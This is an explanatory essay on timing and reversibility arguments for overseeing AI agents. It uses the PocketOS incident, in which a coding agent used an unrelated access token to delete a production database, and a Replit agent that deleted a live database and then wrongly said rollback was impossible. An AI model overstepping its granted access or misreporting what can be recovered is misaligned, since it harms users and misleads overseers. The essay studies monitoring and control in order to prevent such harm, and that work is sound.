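# Reversibility and Timing Arguments for Catching Harmful AI Actions Before Damage

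## What it means to stop harm before it becomes permanent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, querying databases, making payments and sending messages. It often takes many steps without a person watching each one. Some of its mistakes can be fixed in a few minutes, but others are permanent. A developer who wants to let an agent work without a person approving every step therefore needs to argue that whoever watches the agent will step in early enough to help. Much of the difficulty is in finding out which mistakes are permanent.

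### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day by founder Jer Crane, describes what happened. The agent (the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system kept for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also be used to delete production data. In nine seconds, a single call to Railway's programming interface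 (its API) deleted the volume and its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

When Crane posted, more than thirty hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything. PocketOS restored the newest backup it could access, which was three months old. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, while customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their bookings.

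Published accounts disagree about how this ended. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of the past few months, which was a fair reading of Crane's first post but turned out to be wrong. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, writes that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday and credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring the data within thirty minutes. Cooper confirmed the figure, counting from when he and Crane made contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also describes the data as restored, "apparently in full". Crane had publicly attacked Railway and contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to help the company, and his agreement with Cooper is good evidence that the data was restored. The claim that nothing was missing depends mostly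 on Railway's own account.

The rescue came from copies that PocketOS did not know about. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" against events such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's call made these copies look unavailable in the customer's interface, but they still existed. Abdelwahab also writes that a deletion through the API had "no way to undo it", which was true for customers but not for Railway, because it still had the disaster backups.

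Whether an action is irreversible depends on who would undo it and from what saved data. An agent's own opinion is poor evidence. Asked to explain itself, the PocketOS agent described deleting a database volume as the most irreversible action possible. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database and then, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, wrongly claimed that rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery. Owners can be just as unsure what is recoverable. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, an engineer's timeline of a loss in February 2026, records that Amazon's cloud support found a snapshot on its own side and restored the full database about 22 hours after the engineer paid for faster support.

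People also mistake permanent losses for recoverable ones. This is more dangerous than the reverse error, which wastes time, because it leads them to let the action run. Some weeks after the PocketOS rescue, another Railway customer wiped a business's production database with a command typed inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, docrocket-mad cited Abdelwahab's post and asked for the same rescue. According to the reply pinned as the solution, Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume but not a valid command run on an otherwise intact one, and Railway could do nothing without backups that the customer had set up. The customer had to try to reconstruct the data from a copy of the database's files. Both customers had lost the same sort of data on the same host, but whether Railway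 could restore it depended on how it was lost.

### The terms, and a shop's support agent

Suppose an online shop's AI customer-support agent can edit a draft reply, overwrite a customer's record, issue a refund and send an email. Each action has an *effect*, meaning a change outside the model, in a computer system or in the world. The shop's *oversight* consists of the people, models and rules that can detect, block, stop or undo what the agent does.

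An effect is *reversible* if someone with the authority and the saved data can restore the earlier state in full. The draft is reversible as long as the shop keeps old versions, and the customer record is reversible only if something stored the old values before the agent overwrote them. An effect is *compensable* if nobody can erase it but a further action can produce an acceptable state with limited expense and trouble. A mistaken refund is usually compensable, since the shop can ask for the money back or charge the customer again, with some fees and annoyance. An effect is *irreversible* if no available action can restore the earlier state or make up for its loss. An email that discloses one customer's address to another is irreversible because the shop can apologise but can't make the recipient unlearn the address.

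*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) builds a finer classification of agent actions on similar ideas and sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the prior state must exist. The "principal", the actor whose powers are under assessment, must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion met the first condition through the off-site copies. It met the second if the principal was Railway, but not if it was Crane. It failed the third in either case, because rental firms had already spent a Saturday working without their records. Restoring the database recovered their bookings but could not undo that day's disruption.

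Two lengths of time also matter. The *recovery window* runs from an action until its effect can no longer be undone, and is zero for an irreversible action. The *response time* runs from the action until oversight has finished correcting it, so it includes noticing, deciding and repairing. Before the incident, Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but no time to undo one made through the API. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to the API. The response time in the incident was about two days, even though Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes and the repair took half an hour once Crane and Cooper were in touch. Nearly all of the two days seems to have been spent establishing that a copy existed and reaching a person who could restore it.

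A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) traces the definition to the UK Ministry of Defence and describes the practice of listing *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim in the argument could be false. PocketOS had no formal safety case, only the implicit argument that there would be backups if something deleted the data. The defeater was that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, according to a line Crane quotes from Railway's documentation.

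### Two branches

A reversible harmful action by the agent does no permanent harm if oversight catches it and undoes it within its recovery window. The same is true of an irreversible action if something stops it before it runs.

Both branches follow from one inequality. Correction after the fact works when the response time *R* is shorter than the recovery window *W* (*R* < *W*). Better monitoring can make *R* very small but never zero, because a monitor cannot finish correcting an action before it has happened. When *W* is zero, no response is fast enough, and only a check before the action helps. For the shop, reviewing the agent's draft edits every evening may be good enough, but reviewing its emails every minute is not if they have already been sent.

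*Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, takes a similar approach. Most of its defences act before execution, and a rollback mechanism modelled on database transaction logs repairs local damage from actions they miss. According to the paper, rollback may not undo sent emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services, and the design calls for human approval before irreversible actions of that kind.

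Compensable actions fall between the branches. One option is to treat them as reversible and count the cost of reversal as remaining harm, so the shop must catch a wrong refund while it can still reclaim the money. This is reasonable only if the cost has a limit. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a compensable action can still hurt people before any compensation arrives, and the same holds for reversible actions, as the rental firms found. A developer who relies on the first branch must therefore also argue that the harm done between the action and the repair is tolerable.

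The argument also depends on putting each action in the right branch. Crane's token shows how an action can end up in the wrong one without an obviously careless decision. The task was routine, the environment was for testing, and the token was for domains, none of which suggests an action that needs a check beforehand.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes situations, which explains why the second branch cannot be treated as part of the first. In a low-stakes situation, no handful of decisions matters much by itself. What counts is how well the system behaves on average over a long stretch, in which its developers could gather fresh data and retrain it many times. If a system in a low-stakes situation starts behaving badly, its developers see the bad decisions, train on them,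 and change its behaviour before anything irreversible has happened. In a high-stakes situation, one or a few decisions can do unacceptable damage.

The formal version is worth following because it shows exactly where correction gives out. Let U<sub>t</sub>(y) be the value we expect if the AI produces output y at step t and then behaves well at every later step. The cost of one bad decision is the gap between U<sub>t</sub> for a well-behaved system's output and U<sub>t</sub> for the actual output. Added up over all the steps, these gaps equal the total shortfall against a system that behaved well throughout. Let ρ be the largest gap that any single decision can produce, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before training on a decision can affect the system. Over T decisions, the low-stakes goal is to keep the total shortfall within the order of

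ρ · k · √T

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps running. The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining catches up, and Christiano notes that the bound is meaningful only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this form for convex losses, but training neural networks is not a convex problem, so Christiano offers a heuristic argument for them instead. The result also assumes that the training signal scores outputs correctly.

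The definition of U<sub>t</sub> assumes good behaviour from the next step onwards, so a mistake produces only a small gap if later good behaviour can repair it, but counts in full if nothing later can. ρ is therefore close to a measure of the worst irreversible harm the agent could cause.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the shop's worst single mistake costs £50 and the agent makes 200 decisions before a correction takes hold. The shop then risks £10,000, which it may well accept. Now suppose the agent can also attach files to its emails, and sending the full customer list to a stranger would cost £2 million. Faster retraining lowers k, the number of decisions made before a correction takes hold, but k cannot fall below one, so the shop still risks at least £2 million. Correction after the fact cannot reduce the risk further because it does not change ρ, the cost of the worst single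 mistake.

Buhl and colleagues reach the same point by comparing the agent's error rate with the minimum number of bad actions that would produce an unacceptable outcome. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and the agent takes 20,000 actions. It will take about two harmful ones on average. That leaves a comfortable margin if a disaster takes fifty harmful actions, but if it takes only one, and the errors are independent, the chance of disaster is about 86%. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, partly because it relies on continued training to hold the error rate steady during deployment. When the first error may be the disaster, a developer needs evidence in advance that a model that behaves well in training will continue to do so afterwards.

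Retraining changes what the agent does later but leaves the effects of its past actions in place, so being able to undo those effects complements it. A working undo lowers ρ because a mistake that would have counted in full now takes an hour to fix. A check before irreversible actions prevents the worst mistakes, to the extent that it works. The two-branch argument is meant to turn a high-stakes setting into a low-stakes one, and whether it succeeds depends on everything the agent can reach, including a forgotten token in an unrelated file.

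Low stakes do not guarantee a good outcome either. Christiano warns that even if every big change is slow, the world can still deteriorate through many small steps that people don't understand. In the shop, for example, an agent might be slightly too generous with refunds. The shop could reclaim each small refund at first, but if nobody looks at the pattern for a year, it can no longer reclaim the early ones.

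## Comparing response time with the time left to undo an action

To check whether the response time *R* is shorter than the recovery window *W* in a real system, a developer has to break *R* into its parts. If detection takes *D*, the decision takes *J* (for judgement) and the correction takes *C*, the condition becomes

*D* + *J* + *C* < *W*

Splitting the response time into stages shows which one is slow. At PocketOS, nearly all the delay came between the alarm and the repair, so a faster monitor would have saved a few minutes at most.

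Engineers who design safeguards for chemical plants and cars have used the same inequality for decades. They have argued about how much margin to require and when to start measuring the time, and most of their conclusions apply to AI agents too.

### Process safety time

In a chemical plant, a safety instrumented function is an automatic safeguard made up of a sensor, a computer that interprets its readings, and a device, such as a valve, that responds. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in the process industries. *Functional safety* (2008), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the guidance on IEC 61511, gives a typical example in which the time limit is part of the specification: close a particular valve within five seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar.

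That limit comes from the *process safety time*. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, cites the IEC 61508 definition of this as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*, the newer edition adds that this time is a property of the process only. A faster valve shortens the response time but does not extend the process safety time. An agent's recovery window similarly depends on properties of the systems the agent acts on, such as how long a database keeps old values, so better monitoring does not lengthen it.

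A common rule of thumb is that the safeguard should finish within half the process safety time. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for safety engineers, Dearden (2022) explains that the other half allows for safeguards slowing down as they age, because valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. A safeguard that uses half the available time when new can become twice as slow before it exceeds the process safety time. Over ten years, that margin allows the response time to grow by about 7% a year compounded, a figure Dearden calls "disconcertingly high". For electrical parts, which should hardly slow, Dearden suggests assuming 0.5% a year, which needs a much smaller margin. The response time to compare with the process safety time is the one expected at the end of the equipment's service life.

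Ed Marszal, a member of the IEC 61511 committee, also rejects the half rule. In a January 2025 episode of the Kenexis podcast on functional safety, he argues that the safeguard as a whole only has to be faster than the time available. He adds that a single total is little use to the people who build the parts, because a valve supplier needs to know how long the valve may take. His company normally allows one second for the sensor, one for the computer and eight for the valve, because a valve closes at roughly an inch per second. A 30-inch valve needs about 30 seconds, so the engineers have to make an exception and confirm that the process allows the extra time.

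The half rule is a reasonable starting point for a developer who knows little about how much an agent's oversight varies, but it does not replace measurement. Oversight can slow down over time as logs grow, alerts pile up and experienced people leave the on-call rota. Dividing the time among the parts is useful in any case, because it gives each person or program a testable limit.

### The automotive version

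ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018) adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its counterpart to process safety time is the *fault tolerant time interval*, which runs from a fault to the hazardous event that results from it. Mauser and Wagner (2024) state in *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* that the time to detect a fault plus the time to react to it must be less than this interval. Detection includes confirming that the fault is real, so there is no separate term for the decision. Overseers of an AI agent need a separate term because a person often makes the decision and may take longer than all the other steps combined.

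The automotive standard requires engineers to divide the interval among the parts of the system but gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). The way the interval is divided can rule out some designs. In *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles*, Häckel, Meyer and colleagues (2023) fitted a production car with defences against cyberattacks and measured how long the defences took to stop an attack. Handling the attack inside the car took 257 to 328 milliseconds, while sending it through a cloud service took 2,168 to 2,713 milliseconds, about eight times as long. The fault tolerant time interval in a car can range from a few milliseconds to a few seconds, so the cloud route is fast enough for some hazards and too slow for others. Häckel and colleagues also expect some incidents to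 need a security expert to read the logs, which would take longer than any of these intervals.

Some faults leave no time to respond. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization and Transformation* (2015) works through an actuator controller in which any unintended current is immediately dangerous, so the fault tolerant time is 0 seconds. The design has to prevent the current from flowing at all, just as an agent's irreversible actions have to be prevented.

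### When the clock starts

Marszal uses a chemical reactor to show how easily engineers can misjudge the time available. When a cooling pump fails, the coolant keeps flowing for a while before it stops and the reactor begins to warm. The temperature then has to rise past its normal range to the point at which the safeguard trips, and the thermometer lags behind because it sits in a metal sleeve that also has to heat up. The process safety time starts when the pump fails, but the safeguard cannot act during any of these delays.

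Suppose the vessel bursts 20 minutes after the pump fails, and the sensor reaches its trip point after 14. If an engineer buys equipment with a 15-minute response because 15 is less than 20, the valve will close at 29 minutes, nine minutes after the explosion. To prevent this mistake, the IEC 61511 committee was planning in January 2025 to base the requirement on a "maximum equipment response time", which starts at the trip point. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, also separates the time to reach the trip point from the time left afterwards. Dearden also counts from the trip point, because the time of the original failure may be unknown.

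A developer can count response time from the alarm if they also shorten the window by *D*, because *D* + *J* + *C* < *W* is the same condition as *J* + *C* < *W* − *D*. Comparing a response time that starts at the alarm with a window that starts at the action is a mistake. It is easy to make with agents because a team may well record how long it takes to resolve an alert, but a late alert doesn't postpone a backup's expiry date or a payment cut-off. The team can easily avoid the mistake by checking when the action happened, since an agent's tool calls normally leave a timestamp in a log, so Dearden's difficulty seldom arises.

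Measuring response time from the action also covers cases where no alarm ever comes. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (Niedermaier, Heisse and Wagner, 2020) applies the automotive intervals to cloud services and describes a failure at a service that monitors the condition of customers' equipment. A load test overwhelmed a component that distributes traffic, and customers stopped receiving up-to-date information. The provider did not detect the failure and began to respond only after a customer contacted the service desk. Response time could not have been measured from the provider's own alarm, because there was none, even though customers had been without the service since the fault began.

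### The shop's 23 minutes

Suppose the online shop oversees its support agent as follows. A program scans the agent's logs every five minutes. An AI model takes one minute to judge anything suspicious, a person on call answers within 15 minutes, and revoking the agent's access takes two. A harmful action just after a scan has to wait the full five minutes for the next one, so in the worst case the response takes

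5 + 1 + 15 + 2 = 23 minutes

If the person always takes the full 15 minutes, the average response time is 20.5 minutes, since an action at a random moment waits two and a half minutes on average for the next scan. The shop should use 23 minutes, because a fast response to one action does not restore a record lost during a slow response to another. EEMUA's note on process safety time also calls for a response fast enough for worst-case conditions, and Niedermaier and colleagues define the fault tolerant time interval as the *minimum* time from a fault to a possible failure. The test should therefore compare the longest response time with the shortest time left to undo an action.

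The half rule calls for a window of at least 46 minutes. With that much time the person could take 38 minutes to answer instead of 15, and the shop would still be able to act. Here is how the agent's four actions compare, using invented windows:

| Action | Recovery window | Longer than 23 minutes? | At least 46 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft reply | 30 days, while the shop keeps old versions | Yes | Yes |
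| Overwrite a customer record | 40 minutes, while the database keeps the old values | Yes | No |
| Issue a refund | 0 to 60 minutes, until the payment provider's next hourly batch | Not always | Not always |
| Send an email | None | No | No |

There is ample time to correct the draft, but only until someone sends it. If a colleague sends it to the customer after ten minutes, that time runs out then, even if the version history still contains earlier drafts.

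The customer record passes with 17 minutes to spare but fails the half rule. Before accepting that margin, the shop should check what the 23 minutes includes. Revoking access stops the agent from overwriting more records, but it doesn't restore the old values. If restoring them takes another 20 minutes, the real response time is 43 minutes, and the old values are gone by then. Even if restoring them is nearly instant, the margin may not last. Under Dearden's compound model, a response time that grows by 20% a year would go from 23 minutes to 40 in about three years.

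The time left to cancel the refund depends on when in the hour the agent issues it. A refund issued at one minute past the hour waits 59 minutes for the next batch, but one issued just before the hour leaves almost at once. The shortest window is close to zero, so the refund fails the test. Once the batch has gone, the shop cannot cancel the refund and can only try to compensate for it. The email fails the test however fast the shop responds.

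The person on call accounts for 15 of the 23 minutes, so the shop would gain little by concentrating on the scanner, where scanning every minute would save four minutes. Letting the AI model revoke access on its own, with a person reviewing the decision afterwards, would cut the worst case to eight minutes and the half rule's requirement to 16. The record would then pass both tests, as long as the restoration is quick. Some false alarms would interrupt harmless work, but the shop could reverse a mistaken revocation by giving the access back.

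### When both times vary

The worst case is only useful if the limits are real. "A person answers within 15 minutes" may describe most weekdays and be badly wrong at three in the morning. Where no firm limit exists, the shop can choose a small probability ε of being too late that it is prepared to accept, and require

P(*D* + *J* + *C* < *W*) ≥ 1 − ε

Comparing averages would be misleading for the refund. Its average window is 30 minutes, which is longer than the shop's average response of 20.5 minutes. But if the agent issues refunds at random moments, the window is equally likely to be any length from zero to 60 minutes, so a response of *r* minutes comes too late for a share *r*/60 of the refunds. Averaged over the possible responses, 20.5/60, or about 34%, of the wrong refunds would leave before anyone could stop them.

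This calculation assumes that the scan flags every wrong refund. If it misses a share *m* of them, the shop never responds to those at all, and the chance that correction is late or never comes is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × P(*R* ≥ *W*)

where *R* now refers only to the refunds that the scan flags. With *m* at 10%, the 34% becomes about 41%.

It also assumes that the two times are independent, but a busy day may both lengthen the response and shorten the window. Suppose that on one day in twenty the person takes 30 minutes to answer, making the worst-case response 38 minutes instead of 23, and that on one day in twenty heavy traffic makes the database discard old values after 25 minutes instead of 40. Either problem alone is harmless, because a 38-minute response fits in the 40-minute window and a 23-minute response fits in the 25-minute window. If the two problems are unrelated, they coincide on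 one day in 400. If the same sales rush causes both, they coincide on one day in twenty, and the shop is too late twenty times as often as it calculated. A developer who measures the two times separately would not notice this, so it is better to record them together and include the busiest days.

### Measurements on AI agents

Published measurements on agents cover parts of this inequality, but much of the evidence concerns task failure rather than harm.

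Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured how far into a run an alarm comes in *Automata from Agent Traces*. They turned records of agents' steps into compact maps of which kind of step follows which, then built a monitor to detect runs that keep cycling through the same steps. The alarm came on average 32% of the way through runs by SWE-agent, which tries to fix software bugs, and at 56% on a set of airline customer-service tasks. The monitor takes a few thousandths of a millisecond to process a run, so nearly all of the detection time is the wait for the agent to do enough to look suspicious.

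The alarm predicts that the agent will fail its task. On the SWE-agent runs, the monitor caught 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would score slightly higher on F1, the standard measure that combines the first two figures (0.914 against 0.904). Cho and colleagues also tested their method on a benchmark that labels runs as safe or unsafe. The method separated the two fairly well, but the test used complete runs and so gives no detection time.

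A percentage of a run also has to be converted to time since the harmful action before it can be used in the timing condition. In an hour-long run with evenly spaced steps, an alarm at 32% comes after about 19 minutes. If the harmful action came in the second minute, detection took about 17 minutes. If it comes in the fortieth, the alarm comes before the harm. The PocketOS agent did its damage with a single call, which a monitor that looks for repetition isn't designed to flag.

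Detection time can also depend on how fast the agent works. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) studied a monitor that keeps a running score of an agent's "frustration". Signs of trouble raise the score, which fades with a half-life of 150 seconds, and the alarm is on whenever the score is at least 0.7. Modgil replayed 20 recorded debugging runs, keeping the actions the same but varying the pauses between them. With pauses of one second or less, the score reached the threshold in every run and stayed there, so the alarm was on almost constantly. With pauses of 60 seconds, only one run reached the threshold, and with pauses of 150 seconds or more, none did.

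The arithmetic is like that of a leaking bucket. In Modgil's approximate model, the score stays high if the average amount that each action adds, *r*, is at least

(1 − 2<sup>−Δt/150</sup>) × (0.7 − 0.1)

where Δt is the pause in seconds and 0.1 is the score's resting level. In the recorded runs *r* averaged between 0.015 and 0.036. At one second the right-hand side is about 0.003, so the bucket fills, and at 60 seconds it is about 0.145, so it drains faster than the agent fills it. The model gets the scale right but predicted the turning point correctly for only eight of the 20 runs.

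A monitor is no use for timing if it never fires, which makes *D* infinite, or if it fires constantly, which moves the delay into *J* because a person has to work out which alarm matters. Modgil found two changes that help. Counting actions instead of seconds made the monitor behave identically at every pace, and firing only when the score first crosses the threshold produced at most three alarms per run. Those alarms may still be badly timed. In Modgil's earlier work, three trained people marked where they would have stepped in, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance.

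Modgil timed five live debugging runs with a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and found a median gap of 1.53 seconds between actions. At that pace, an agent could take about 900 actions during the shop's 23-minute response. In the first version of the paper, Modgil concluded that real coding agents generally keep such a monitor in constant alarm. A later correction withdrew that claim because, in a companion study of larger models in a production system, agents were slower, sessions were shorter, and the monitor accumulated too little evidence to reach its limit. All of this concerns debugging, and none of the runs involved harm.

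The closest match to the full condition comes from Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, who tested an incident-response system on agents that had done something harmful or risky. AIR checks each relevant tool call after it finishes, using rules in plain language such as "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory". The agent itself, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, decides whether the rule applies and carries out the repair. It then writes a new rule to block similar actions in future, a step the paper calls eradication. Xiao and colleagues report these times in seconds:

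| Agent | Check | Response | Eradication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Acts in a simulated household | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
| Uses a web browser | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

The check and response together take between 17 and 38 seconds and correspond roughly to *D* + *J* + *C*. Eradication doesn't count towards the response time, because it protects later runs and doesn't change the present effect. AIR starts timing when the check begins, after the tool call has finished, so a developer should add the time the action took. Even with the agent's entire execution time added, the total is less than two minutes, which would fit well within the 40-minute window for the shop's customer records.

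A shop could not count on results this good. The measured responses involve no people, who account for most of the shop's delay. Xiao and colleagues also wrote the rules by hand from each benchmark's list of risks, but a real agent may do something nobody listed. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection for the code-running agent fell to about 85%. Each time in the table is a single figure for a whole type of agent, so it is unsuitable as a worst case. Even with the handwritten rules, AIR detected all 143 incidents the household agent caused but repaired only 134, which leaves nine with no finite response time.

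The code-running agent shows that response speed stops mattering once an action can't be undone. Xiao and colleagues treat 18 of its 25 incident categories as irreversible, including posting sensitive files online and deleting sensitive files, and record no repairs for those 18. AIR detected all eight deletions within its usual few seconds and then wrote rules to block future attempts, but the files were already gone.

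## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Database engineers had to sort actions by whether a system could undo them long before AI agents existed. *The Transaction Concept*, a 1981 paper by the computer scientist Jim Gray, describes a transaction as a group of actions of which either all or none take effect. If a transaction fails halfway, the system has to undo the steps it has already taken, but it can only undo some of them. Gray therefore divided actions into three kinds. The system doesn't need to undo *unprotected* actions, such as writing to a temporary file. It can undo *protected* actions, such as ordinary database updates, and must do so if the transaction fails. It cannot undo *real* actions once they have happened. Gray's examples of these include operating cash dispensers and aeroplane wings.

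When the system makes a protected change, it logs the old value so that it can restore it. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth, which let him retrace his steps but could not bring the Minotaur back to life. A log entry cannot undo a real action, so the system delays real actions until the rest of the transaction has succeeded.

Gray also noticed that much of what people call undoing is really compensation. A travel agent cannot erase a flight booking that the airline has already recorded, so the agent has to cancel it with a new transaction. If no program can put things right, Gray suggests that the compensating step might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008), points out that real actions can have compensation too, and for a fired missile suggests "debit quantity on hand and send apologies".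 Lindsay's example illustrates that a compensating action always exists if there is no limit on the harm it can leave behind.

Gray's categories suit a database because its designers know what every operation does. An AI agent uses tools from many companies, and a single tool, such as one that runs any command it receives, can take actions of all three kinds.

### Five classes for agent actions

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4:

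| Class | Criterion | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up the returns policy |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the principal can write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change | Editing a draft that has a version history |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited, knowable cost | Refunding a regular customer |
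| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing a customer's login details |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Sending an email to a customer |

An action is R1 only if it meets all three conditions for exact restoration. A log of every change may contain the old values without giving anyone a way to restore them.

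The simpler division into reversible, compensable and irreversible effects has no equivalent of R3. Neither does *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can adapt to new instructions, which adds only a class for actions that change nothing. R3 matters for timing because someone may be able to repair the effect, but nobody can give an upper limit for the correction time *C*, so a developer cannot show that *D* + *J* + *C* is less than *W*. Crane faced this uncertainty after the PocketOS deletion and got the data back only after two days and only through another company. A developer should therefore plan to stop R3 actions before they run, even though some would turn out to be repairable.

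An action takes the class of its worst effect. If a tool saves a file and emails a copy to a supplier, the call is R4, even if the file is easy to delete. A call that the classifier does not recognise is also R4. This default will sometimes hold up harmless work, but the opposite default would let an unknown tool cause permanent damage. The default doesn't help when a developer is wrong about a tool they recognise, as Crane was about the token for managing domains.

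A recognised tool starts in the class of the broadest action it can take, and rules about its arguments can then lower the class. Waghmare and Sufi advise that such a rule describe a narrow, safe form of the call, rather than just check that the call contains nothing obviously dangerous. In the database language SQL, for example, a command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data. If an argument is missing or fits no rule, the call stays in the tool's original class.

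### The shop's four actions

Editing a draft reply is R1 if the shop keeps old versions, can restore them itself, and does not show drafts to customers. If the shop keeps no old versions, the edit destroys the previous wording and is R4, even if that wording was unimportant, because the classes describe whether recovery is possible, not how much anyone would mind the loss.

Overwriting a customer record is R4 if nothing saves the old values. The shop can lower it to R1 by declaring what it will save, how it will restore the data and how long it will keep the copy. Someone or something must confirm that the copy exists before each call, and if the copy fails, the call goes back to R4. The rating also depends on the call's arguments. Changing a phone number can be R1, but changing a password is R3, because Waghmare and Sufi put every credential change there. They also don't let a saved copy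 of a file cover payments or automated processes that the change sets off. For example, if a new delivery address causes the warehouse to dispatch a parcel, restoring the old address won't bring the parcel back.

A refund is usually R2. It is R1 if the payment provider's hourly batch hasn't left and nobody has told the customer, but the batch may leave almost immediately, so the shop should plan for R2. Money sent to a bank account that a stranger supplied in a chat may never come back, so that kind of refund is R3 at best.

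Sending an email to a customer is rated R4. If the email tool has an option to save the message as a draft, a rule can recognise that exact option and lower the call's rating to R1. If the option is misspelt, the call stays at R4.

*Revisable by Design* defines a "reversibility ratio" for each task and says that the available tools determine it and that it is known before the agent starts. The shop's refund is a counterexample, at least for single actions, because the same tool call with the same arguments changes class when the batch leaves. Developers can safely rely on a class assigned in advance only if it covers the worst circumstances in which the agent might make the call.

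### Disclosure, reads and sequences

Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even when the sender can delete the stored copy, because a reader cannot unlearn a message. They do not let a developer lower that class while the action remains a disclosure. They are more lenient about incidental notifications. If the shop's agent moves a delivery date and the system automatically tells the customer, the class depends on whether the shop can move the date back. Waghmare and Sufi admit that this boundary needs clearer guidance. For a safety case, the content of the notification seems a better test, because an automatic message that includes another customer's address does the same harm as an email the agent wrote that includes it.

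Actions that only read data are harder to place. They count as R0 because they change nothing, but if they reveal private data to the wrong person, the disclosure cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, lists retrieving and displaying patients' medical records among the groups of tool calls with the highest average risk.

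A read can also send data out. To fetch a web page, an agent sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the address in that request can contain a customer's details. Waghmare and Sufi address this by tracking the session. Once the agent has read any data, every later call that could carry data outside rises to R4, unless all its destinations are on an approved list. When they replayed recorded agent runs, this rule would have paused extra attack actions, in every case only because it treated web reads as a possible leak.

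Some sequences of actions do permanent damage even though each step looks reversible. Suppose the shop's agent deletes the only backup of the customer database. If the live data is intact, the shop can easily make a new backup. Deleting the live data is also repairable if the backup still exists. If the agent deletes both, the data is gone. A classifier that looks up each deletion in a fixed list could rate both as R1.

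Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, handle part of this problem by looking for a way back before each action runs. Their program assembles a sequence of steps π that should reverse the proposed action and gives it the score of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), taken over the steps *u* in π

An exact inverse scores up to 1, depending on the rule writer's confidence in it. A compensating step scores that confidence multiplied by one minus the loss that remains. An effect on an outside system scores 0. With a confidence of 0.95 and a remaining loss of 0.1, undoing a refund would score 0.855, which passes the paper's threshold of 0.80. With a remaining loss of 0.2, it would score 0.76, and the program would block the refund.

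Taking the minimum score means that one irreversible step gives the whole sequence a low score. This would not help with the two deletions if each had a high score, because their minimum would also be high. But the program also reconstructs the state of the data at every turn, so a rule that counts the second deletion as reversible only while a backup exists would no longer apply. Checking the current state before each step can therefore prevent this kind of loss, provided that someone has written the condition into the rule. Catching a leak also requires a record of what the agent has read, because the current state of the database does not show this.

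Kang and colleagues also found that strict sorting can make an agent less useful. They tested the program with six AI models in simulated customer service, blocking any action that scored below the threshold. With the program, four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but five did worse on retail tasks, which are closest to the shop's work. One model's average retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the blocking prevented. One plausible reason retail scores suffered more is that retail customers often ask for things that are hard to reverse.

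### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools. Each server usually offers tools for one service. They labelled 115 tools R4, which is 21% of the total and 57% of the tools that change anything. AI helped draft the labels, and all of them are still drafts.
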